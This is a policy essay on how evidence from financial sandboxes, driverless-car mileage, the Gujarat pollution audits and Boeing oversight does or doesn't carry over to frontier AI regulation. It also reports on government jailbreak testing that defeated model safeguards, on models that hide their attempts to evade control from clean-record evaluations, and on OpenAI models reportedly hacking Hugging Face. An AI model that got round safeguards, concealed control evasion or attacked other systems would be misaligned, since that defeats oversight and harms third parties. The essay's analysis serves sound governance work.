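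On consumer protection, the FCA cites what it did, while Allen wants to know what happened to customers. The FCA's own 2017 review counted it as a success that staff had worked with firms to tailor safeguards to each test. Liability under Article 57 lets people claim compensation, but this helps only with harm that they can trace to the test and that money can repair.

Allen is least convincing when she doubts that generative AI brings much public benefit, citing failures such as a model that couldn't count the letter "r" in "strawberry". AI has advanced so far since then that this part of the article is out of date. But her argument about sandboxes doesn't depend on this point, since a very capable product can still harm people who never chose to use it.

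Allen is right that nobody has shown that sandboxes reduce harm or improve rules, though they may do both. A legislator who sets one up for those purposes is therefore running an experiment, and should collect the evidence that earlier sandboxes didn't.

### Government testing of frontier models before release

The closest frontier equivalent of a sandbox is pre-release model testing by government institutes in the UK and the US. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5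 Sonnet.

The arrangement differs from the FCA's sandbox in ways that affect what anyone can learn from it:

| Feature | FCA sandbox | Early UK and US pre-release testing |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Firms test on real customers and report to the FCA | Institutes run their own tests, with access that the company grants |
| Leverage | Firms need authorisation to sell | Companies take part voluntarily and can release the model anyway |
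| Publication | The FCA names the firms it accepts | The institutes published joint reports on both models, after release |
| Number of firms | 118 in the first five rounds | Two in the first US agreements |

Leverage is the most important difference. A financial firm has a strong reason to cooperate with the FCA, because it wants permission to sell its product. The institutes had no such permission to give, so they depended on developers to offer a model, allow enough time to test it and reveal enough about how it worked. Such a test can uncover a fault, but a clean result is less informative, because the testers may have lacked the access to find one. A law could fix this by making release conditional on testing, but that would be a different scheme from the one that produced the results so far.

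Cornelli and colleagues could compare firms that had entered the sandbox with firms still waiting, because the FCA admitted about 25 at a time. Researchers can't build a convincing comparison group from a handful of frontier developers, each at a different stage and under different pressures. If a developer strengthens its safeguards after a government test, nobody can be sure that the test caused the change.

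Limiting the number of users also reduces risk less for a frontier model than for a loan app. The harm from a loan app grows with the number of customers, but a single user could be enough if the danger is help with a biological weapon. The institutes therefore have to test dangerous abilities in controlled conditions and infer what would happen outside. The FCA's firms could skip that inference because they had real customers.

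The EU may create a sandbox somewhere in between. The amended Article 57 lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, set up its own. It would cover certain AI systems when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. That could include a frontier developer's own products, but small and medium-sized companies would get priority over the largest developers. The OECD's article leaves open how public institutions can build the expertise to supervise sandboxes for frontier-level systems.

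In one respect, legislators could learn more about safety from pre-release testing than they have from the FCA's sandbox. When the American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) on the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they defeated the built-in safeguards in most cases. An institute can report such a fault, wait for the developer to respond and run the same test again. It needs no comparison group, because the model is unlikely to become harder to jailbreak unless somebody changes it or the safeguards around it. Repeating the test would show whether the developer fixed the fault, provided the institute also tried new jailbreaks, since a developer could block the known ones without fixing the underlying weakness.

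## Checking how large and how rare the harms are

Even a pilot that measures the right outcome against a fair comparison can be a poor guide to frontier risks if the harms it measured were small and common. The legislator's third step is to compare the size and frequency of the harms in the two settings. This matters most when someone defends a rule by saying that nothing terrible happened while it was in force, because the strength of that evidence depends on how many chances there were for something terrible to happen.

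### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a pilot covers n separate uses of an AI system, each with the same unknown chance p of a serious failure. If the uses are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more likely, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians ask how large p could be before a clean record would be surprising, and they usually draw the line at a 5% chance:

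(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 uneventful deployments is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The true rate may be much lower, but a system that fails in 0.3% of deployments would complete about one in twenty such pilots without a failure. If a government then used that system in a million cases, it would have about 3,000 failures.

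The rule is standard in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons because some were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, used it to plan its sample size, calculating that even if none of 1,250 patients had liver trouble, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4 per 1,000.

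The same arithmetic applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials. Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000 conversations without a leak, but only 50 of them are in Mandarin. The bound for Mandarin is 3/50, or 6%, twenty times the 0.3% bound for the whole pilot.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety if nobody looked hard for failures. When researchers report that a treatment had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the people running an AI pilot would notice only half of its serious failures, 1,000 apparently clean uses are still compatible with a serious failure rate of 0.6%.

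A clean record rules out a given failure rate only if that rate would have produced about three failures by now. A legislator who wants to rule out a yearly chance of catastrophe above 1 in 1,000 for each frontier developer would therefore need about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe. With ten developers, that would take about three centuries, even if the developers and their models never changed.

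### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Driverless cars are a good test of this reasoning, because they cause both common and rare harms and their owners count every mile. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they were as safe as human drivers. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, a figure found by dividing three by that rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

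Real cars will have some failures, so Kalra and Paddock also worked out how many miles it would take to estimate a failure rate to within 20%. This requires about 96 failures, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96, where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. Applying their two formulas to the human rates for deaths, injuries and crashes gives:

| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles that bound the rate | Miles that estimate it to within 20% |
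|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

The safer the cars become, the longer it takes to measure how safe they are.

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, has covered almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's own safety data. They had about 182 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. They had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

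The gap in injuries is far too large for chance to explain, since chance would move a count of 182 by only about 15% either way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside group, found a similar pattern in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), with 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates per million miles as 1.28 for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had 203, so a fifth of Waymo's total mileage was enough to show that its cars crash less often.

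Waymo's published figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant finding on deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the 270 million miles Waymo has covered, so even a record with no deaths would be barely distinguishable from theirs. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo's trial is huge by the standards of AI governance, but it is barely long enough to support any conclusion about deaths, which happen on American roads every day.

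The mileage also has to come from the right conditions. When safety engineers discussed the RAND figures on a mailing list, one calculated that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that this holds only if the cars meet the same conditions as human drivers, and equally often. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets and leaves out freeways, where it has driven much less. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, as Sataua (2026) reported for Fortune in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The ban doesn't contradict the 82% figure, because the two concern different roads. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who studies automated vehicles, also told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so results from older miles may not apply to today's cars.

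Some statisticians think the rule of three is too pessimistic because it ignores everything except the count. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that analysts should combine a clean record with whatever else they know, and that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when used in later decisions. A researcher who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem argued similarly in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety. The researcher reasoned that engineers take many precautions when building a driverless car, so safe miles add to confidence they already have. But the researcher also found that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a safe period depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

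I think this is right, but it helps much more with cars than with frontier models. Engineers know a lot about how cars kill people, but nobody has a complete list of what might go wrong with frontier models, as Carpenter and colleagues object. So two legislators who strongly disagree about the danger will still strongly disagree after a few years without incident.

Testers can sometimes create a rare situation instead of waiting for it to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are better evidence about deaths than a few million more uneventful miles, but the reconstructed crashes include only mistakes that humans make. Similarly, testers who try to jailbreak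 a frontier model can produce thousands of dangerous requests in a week, but only of kinds that somebody has thought of.

### One model, many users

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and frontier models can badly violate this assumption. If 10,000 offices each have their own AI tool, and each tool independently has a 1% chance of failing in any year, about 100 tools will fail every year. The total will almost always be between 70 and 130.

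Now suppose that all 10,000 offices use the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that makes it fail everywhere. The average is still 100 failures a year (1% of 10,000), but in 99 years out of 100 there are no failures, and in the other year there are 10,000. The chance of seeing no failures in ten years is 0.99^10, or about 0.90.

After those ten years, the separate tools would have failed about 1,000 times and the shared model most likely never. The shared model would look far safer, even though its record contains only ten independent trials, one for each year. With ten clean trials, the 95% upper bound on its yearly failure rate is 26%. Applying the rule of three to its 100,000 clean office-years would wrongly put that bound at 0.003%, when the true rate is more than 300 times that.

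The record is still weak evidence when combined with prior knowledge. Suppose a legislator initially thinks the model is equally likely to have no such fault or to have one that carries the 1% yearly risk. Ten clean years with thousands of users reduce the probability of the fault only from 50% to 47.5%, so the legislator has learned almost nothing about the danger that matters most.

Real systems fall between these extremes. Companies that build on a frontier model add their own safeguards, so some faults will affect only some products. Hiring tools can also share faults if many employers buy from the same vendor. The legislator should therefore ask how many separate systems produced any record of safe use, and treat the number of users as a measure of how much harm a shared fault could do.

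In a small example from the events that led to California's freeway ban, three Waymo cars drove into the same construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November 2026, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. A badly marked closure might fool three human drivers as well, but cars that run the same software are more likely to repeat each other's mistakes. Kalra and Paddock also list crashes caused by cyberattacks among the new risks of driverless cars. An attack on software shared by a whole fleet could cause more crashes in an hour than the fleet had in years, and the fleet's average crash rate before the attack would not reflect that risk.

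A shared system also has an advantage, since it may be easier to correct than thousands of separate ones when a harm leaves time for a second attempt. Waymo could stop freeway rides in every city at once, and one software change can correct every car. No authority could retrain all the human drivers in California in a week.

### When correction comes too late

Low-stakes pilots leave time for a second attempt, so they can rely on correcting errors afterward. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why this strategy fails for the worst risks. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters like Bhopal by trial and error, because these had happened many times and humanity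 survived each one. With an existential risk, Bostrom wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People also can't necessarily rely on institutions that grew out of experience with other hazards. Bostrom concluded that society has to anticipate such threats and pay for prevention in advance.

Complaints procedures, compensation schemes and product recalls all grew out of repeated, survivable failures. They may be excellent, but their success is evidence about how well they deal with the second failure and later ones. If the first failure is the one that matters, a legislator borrowing a rule needs evidence that it prevents that failure.

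Rarity makes this worse. In the example of the shared model, a legislator who waits for a failure before acting has a 90% chance of not seeing one in the first decade, but there is a 26% chance that one happens within thirty years. If the failure is irreversible, the evidence arrives too late to be useful.

However, Bostrom's argument in its strict form covers much less than the new state laws do. An incident that killed 60 people would exceed California's threshold, and it would be irreversible for them and their families, but the legislature would survive and could change the law. Bostrom would call this an endurable disaster. The case for acting beforehand is still strong, because 60 deaths is a terrible way to learn a lesson, but legislators have to weigh those deaths against the drawbacks of the rule, including the chance that regulators guard against the wrong thing, as the early steam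 train authorities did.

Other harms, such as the theft of a frontier model, fall between the two because society would survive them but couldn't undo them. Legislators can use what they learn from the first theft to protect the next model, but they can't use it to repair the loss.

### Learning from smaller failures

The best reply to Bostrom is that society can learn about most disasters before they happen. Large accidents usually follow smaller failures with the same causes, and many of the harms from frontier models are common enough to study directly.

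For common harms such as fraud, ordinary software attacks and self-harm, a frontier model resembles a very large pilot, so lessons about counting and reducing harm can carry over. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to look at deliberate misuse such as cyberattacks, unintended errors, theft of models and user data, and social effects such as addiction and self-harm. Many of these harms happen often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals use a model to defraud 10,000 people a year. Chance alone would move that total by about 200 either way, so the effect of a rule that prevented 1,000 of these frauds would be clear within a year, provided that somebody recorded the cases and nothing else changed.

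Precursors also make it possible to measure the risk of a rare disaster by testing each step that leads to it. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail at once: the model gives dangerous help, the company's monitoring misses it, and a laboratory supplier fails to check a suspicious order. If each fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Showing directly that the risk is this low would take three million attempts without a disaster. But 300 tests of each safeguard without a failure, 900 in total, are enough to bound each failure rate at 1%. The resulting bound is somewhat pessimistic because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains, combining several cautious bounds makes the result more cautious still.

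The calculation can also be far too optimistic. If a disguise that gets past the model always gets past the monitoring too, the chance of disaster rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. Testing each safeguard alone would never reveal this, so testers have to attack the safeguards together. A determined attacker can also keep trying. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, a safeguard that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of letting an attacker through at least once in 300 independent attempts.

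Precursors also can't be used to estimate how often the disaster itself will happen unless people know what share of small failures turn into large ones. Waymo's data show how much that share can vary. For human drivers on the same streets, about one injury crash in 18 was serious or fatal. For Waymo's cars it was about one in 60, partly because they avoided some types of crash much better than others. They had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. The comparison is rough because Waymo's human benchmark adjusts for unreported injury crashes but not for unreported serious ones. The lower share for Waymo's cars is reassuring, but nobody knows the share for frontier models because no catastrophe of the kind the state laws describe has happened yet.

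Regulators can still act on a precursor without knowing that share, as the freeway ban shows. Similar incidents in May 2026 had already led to a restriction, and Waymo paused its freeway rides, made changes and gradually resumed them from late July. Its cars kept entering construction zones. The state imposed the ban after the closure in Burlingame and another incident, in which a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Sataua reports that Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

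The first correction failed, which was tolerable because the failures were harmless. The regulator could see the cars on a public road, recognised what might have happened at freeway speed and had the power to stop them. A frontier developer may see a similar warning inside the company, where no outsider would know of it unless a rule required developers to report near misses.

The reply is therefore strongest for disasters that build up visibly. If criminals used frontier models for ever larger attacks on hospitals and power companies, there would be many smaller attacks to learn from before the worst one. The reply is weaker for biological weapons, because one person might need to succeed only once and the request to the model could look like ordinary research. There are still some precursors, such as jailbreaks that testers find and suspicious orders that suppliers refuse, but a regulator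 has to look for them.

Evidence from a pilot without incidents is weakest for a model that hides its attempts to evade control, because such a model and a safe one could produce the same record. More months without incidents wouldn't help a legislator tell them apart. That would take tests designed to expose the concealment, and some reason to think the model couldn't recognise them as tests.

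## Checking the incentives of developers, auditors and regulators

A company can also keep a clean record by not looking for faults or not reporting the ones it finds. The legislator's fourth step is to ask what developers, auditors and regulators gained from honest information in the pilot, and whether they still would at the frontier. A rule that relied on honest reports in the pilot may stop working if those reporting have more to lose from honesty.

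### What developers gain from finding faults

Companies that volunteer for a pilot usually benefit from being open. A start-up in the FCA's sandbox wanted authorisation and investors, and it was more likely to get both if the regulator understood its product. Admitting faults also did little harm, because the firm had few customers and could fix the product before a full launch.

A frontier developer can lose much more by being honest than a developer running a low-stakes pilot. Brundage and colleagues describe the conflict of interest a company faces when it competes on capability and speed but also decides whether its own model is too risky to release. Its safety staff may be pressured to test less or approve the model early. A careless rival can also avoid the costs that a careful developer bears and still make the same claims about safety.

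Developers have some reasons to want scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues note that it can catch a fault before it causes an expensive incident, reassure large customers and provide evidence in court that the company acted responsibly. These reasons are strongest for faults that hurt customers. A bank will pay for assurance that a model won't delete its files, but it has little commercial reason to pay to reduce the chance that a stranger uses the model to make a weapon.

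Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that disclose attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. Mission Local reports that California's attorney general announced an investigation after OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, an incident that state officials said fell below the legal threshold for reporting. The example is imperfect because Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed similar incidents within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, so scrutiny of one company doesn't always silence the others.

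Companies can avoid having bad news to report by skipping risk assessments or doing them badly. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies have a reason to do this if only an assessment triggers a duty to report and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous fault. An assessment costs $1 million and always finds the fault if there is one. The company then has to report it and delay the release, which costs $50 million. If nobody looks, a faulty model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs the company $200 million and everyone else $5 billion. The expected costs are:

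- **if the company assesses the model:** $1 million + 10% × $50 million = $6 million
- **if it doesn't:** 10% × 10% × $200 million = $2 million for the company, and 10% × 10% × $5 billion = $50 million for everyone else

The company saves $4 million by skipping the assessment. Making the assessment free wouldn't change its decision, because reporting and delay would still have an expected cost of $5 million. A fine for skipping it would have to exceed $4 million, or $8 million if the regulator catches only half of the companies that do so.

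Real penalties may be too small to have this effect. Late amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue. Bad publicity may deter such a company more than the fine, but only if someone discovers the violation.

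Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for assessments, having companies report at regular intervals, and letting them submit anonymous or combined reports. Regular reports would help because a company couldn't avoid them by leaving a particular model untested. Anonymity would probably help less than in a pilot with hundreds of firms, since readers could often guess which of the few frontier developers a report described.

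### Who pays the auditor

Independent auditors are meant to look for problems that companies would rather not find. But an auditor paid by the company also has a reason not to find them, because the company may not hire it again after a harsh report. The risk is greater when the auditor gets most of its income from a few large clients. Brundage and colleagues blame this dependence for the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard.

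The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measured their pollution during three visits a year and reported to the plant and the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

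Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit. They randomly chose about half of the plants to follow new rules for two years, starting in 2009:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
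- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. The new rules cut false reports by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from using better auditors.

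Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, although that figure depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the reduction came from plants far above it.

A legislator who copies only one part of this reform can't expect the same result, because Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package. They argue that the parts support each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks their readings. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can secretly pay its assigned auditor. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus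 mattered by itself, but the researchers didn't randomise that part.

The reform also had no clear effect on the share of plants that avoided audits altogether. About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year.

### Taking the Gujarat reform to the frontier

Central payment of auditors is the easiest part to copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by the regulator or a levy on the industry could pay them, but don't recommend one of these because there is little evidence on which works best. Only a few companies need audits, so even a small levy could pay for many more auditors.

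Random assignment is harder for frontier AI because there are so few auditors. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms produced 340 reports, or about eight each. A typical firm could survive losing one client, and the regulator could do without an auditor that cheated. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20.

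These organisations also specialise. Apollo focuses on deception by AI models, for example, while SecureBio assesses biological risks, so random assignment could send the wrong experts. The regulator could assign mixed teams instead, but it still couldn't credibly threaten to ban a bad auditor if only one or two others could do the work. Even so, assigning auditors from a short list would stop developers from choosing a lenient one, which was one of the main problems in Gujarat.

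Repeat checks worked in Gujarat because an independent engineer could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet, usually within a couple of weeks. A second team could repeat some parts of a frontier audit in a similar way, such as rerunning a test on the same version of a model or checking whether the company kept the logs it said it kept. It can't check a judgement about the company's safety culture in the same way, because two honest auditors might disagree. A government institute such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff, could provide the second team, but it would have to save the audited version of the model before the developer changed it.

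Paying auditors centrally also doesn't stop developers from controlling what those auditors see. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate its agents' behaviour around the Hugging Face attack, but Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities much earlier. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. An evaluator that refuses such terms may get no access, and one that publishes harsh findings may not get access to the next model. An auditor in Gujarat needed access to a factory's outlets and chimneys, and the law already required the factory to provide it. Frontier auditors would need a similar legal right of access.

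The last thing to check is enforcement. Accurate reports mattered to the owners of the Gujarat plants because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. The regulator ordered a disconnection or threatened closure in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was just above the limit. This probably explains why the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. A law that provides honest auditors for frontier developers but imposes only small fines may produce accurate reports without changing behaviour much.

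Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment across the state. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software, introduced in March 2015, that picks the auditor so that neither auditors nor officials can choose. The regulator had helped to test the reform it would run, which avoided one difficulty of the Kenyan teacher programme. But 3ie, which helped to fund the research, credits unusual local conditions, including courts that oversaw pollution control and broad agreement, even among auditors and industry, that the old system was failing. Legislators can't count on similar agreement about frontier audits.

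### Regulators who depend on the companies they oversee

In a pilot, a regulator can often check what a company tells it because the product is narrow, the company needs the regulator's approval, and the regulator's staff can examine the records. The regulator's main temptation is to call its own pilot a success. By contrast, frontier model companies have most of the information and experts, so a regulator may have to rely on their account even when it suspects a problem.

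The US Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of Boeing is an example of where this can lead. The agency had long allowed aircraft manufacturers to certify some of their own work, and gradually let them certify more. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing eventually certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests while working for the company. In internal surveys, 39% of them felt "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers often overruled experts who did raise concerns. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

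The 96% figure doesn't prove that delegation caused the crashes, since many parts of an aircraft are routine and commercial aviation has an exceptional safety record. The survey results are more worrying, because they suggest that the people whose job was to warn the regulator were afraid to. Delegation had also grown during years when flying was very safe, and a good record made it easy to believe the arrangement worked. The state laws on frontier models don't require a regulator to approve a model before release, so developers start with even more discretion than Boeing had.

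To rely less on the companies, governments would need better experts, but they struggle to match what developers pay. OpenAI has cited this shortage to argue against state regulation. In a letter to the bill's author, OpenAI (2024) warned that states would compete with the federal government for scarce talent. Lehane (2025) told Governor Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* that states can't do the kind of testing federal agencies can. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but the shortage is real, and Brundage and colleagues describe the same problem.

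They propose that private auditors do most of the auditing while governments set standards and punish negligent audits. A regulator would then need fewer experts, but still enough to recognise a bad audit. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI developers or promote such audits, so the legislator should check their incentives too. The Gujarat trial supports their case for independent auditors, but it doesn't show that private auditors are better than government inspectors.

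The state can also depend on the industry. In his letter, Lehane reminded Newsom that AI companies add billions of dollars to California's budget, and warned against driving smaller developers away. A city that requires bias audits of hiring software is unlikely to fear that employers will leave because of them. California has more reason to worry about losing AI companies, whether or not they would leave.

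### OpenAI's change of position on California's law

OpenAI's position on frontier AI rules in California has shifted considerably, which makes it a useful test of how to interpret a company's support for a rule:

- **August 2024:** OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a bill that would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. It wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models and suggested that states could deal with issues such as bias in hiring. Newsom vetoed the bill.
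- **August 2025:** While legislators were considering SB 53, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. According to The Next Web, it didn't support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it.
- **August 2026:** OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could break through another company's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

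The request may reflect a real concern about safety. It had just become clear that OpenAI's own models could do serious damage before release. OpenAI argues that policymakers have limited time left to set lasting safeguards, and says it has expanded its own monitoring during training and evaluation. It also supported state laws before the Hugging Face attack became public. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), a post dated the day before Hugging Face's announcement, praised the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

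A company worried about safety would also have good reason to want a law instead of acting alone. If every developer would be safer going more slowly but would lose customers by slowing down alone, a rule that binds all of them can leave them all better off.

The other explanation is that the rule would protect OpenAI from competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the new requirements would raise costs for smaller developers and could create a "moat" around established ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). OpenAI itself wrote in 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often can't. Kimura added that the protections might still be necessary.

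The competitive advantage would be narrower than this suggests, at least at first. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with revenue of at least $500 million a year, so most start-ups would be exempt unless California extended the new requirements to them. The rivals most likely to face higher costs are other large developers that haven't yet built such monitoring.

OpenAI would ask for this rule under either explanation. It says that its new safeguards have already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it would gain if its rivals had to adopt them too, whatever its motives. OpenAI's support for a rule is better evidence of concern about safety when the rule would burden OpenAI itself. Its backing for the Illinois law, which requires annual independent audits, is therefore stronger evidence than the August request, which mainly concerns monitoring that developers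 would do themselves.

The legislator can judge the proposal without deciding what OpenAI's motives are. If a developer does its own monitoring and the law doesn't set how thorough it must be, the developer can still avoid trouble by not looking very hard. The amendment would need to set a minimum standard for monitoring and require an auditor, neither chosen nor paid by the developer, to check that the monitoring works.

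## Checking whether evidence survives rising capability

Even an honest auditor can only describe a system as it was on the day of the test. The legislator's fifth step is to ask how long a finding stays true after the developer changes the system, and how anyone would notice when it no longer is.

Findings about a fixed-purpose tool can stay valid for quite a long time. Software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs will be doing much the same work next year, even if the mix of applicants shifts or the vendor updates the product. An auditor can test it on last year's applications, which probably resemble next year's, so a yearly audit suits this kind of product.

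Nobody can write a complete list of uses for a general-purpose model. Its developer updates it every few months and connects it to web browsers, email and company code, and customers use it in ways no tester thought of. With a new tool, an unchanged model that could only give bad advice can now act on it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Hiring software built on a frontier model has the same problem, so some of the older lessons are becoming outdated even in the setting they came from.

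### How fast the models are changing

The time horizon is a common measure of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, timed on human experts, that an AI agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. An agent is a model that uses tools and works through many steps with little human direction. GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

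When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to build. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would use 3,200 hours of their time. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities had also become harder to measure.

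The speed of the trend is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A legislator's decision about how often to repeat an audit depends mostly on the speed, so uncertainty about the horizons matters less for it.

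Progress has probably sped up as well. METR studied Anthropic in October 2026, and its central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks most of the speedup probably comes from AI doing AI research.

Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do in real work. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. METR also says that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that agents do worse on messy tasks. Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt forecasts about whole occupations, but they are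 less reassuring about cyberattacks, because a break-in either works or doesn't, much like a benchmark task.

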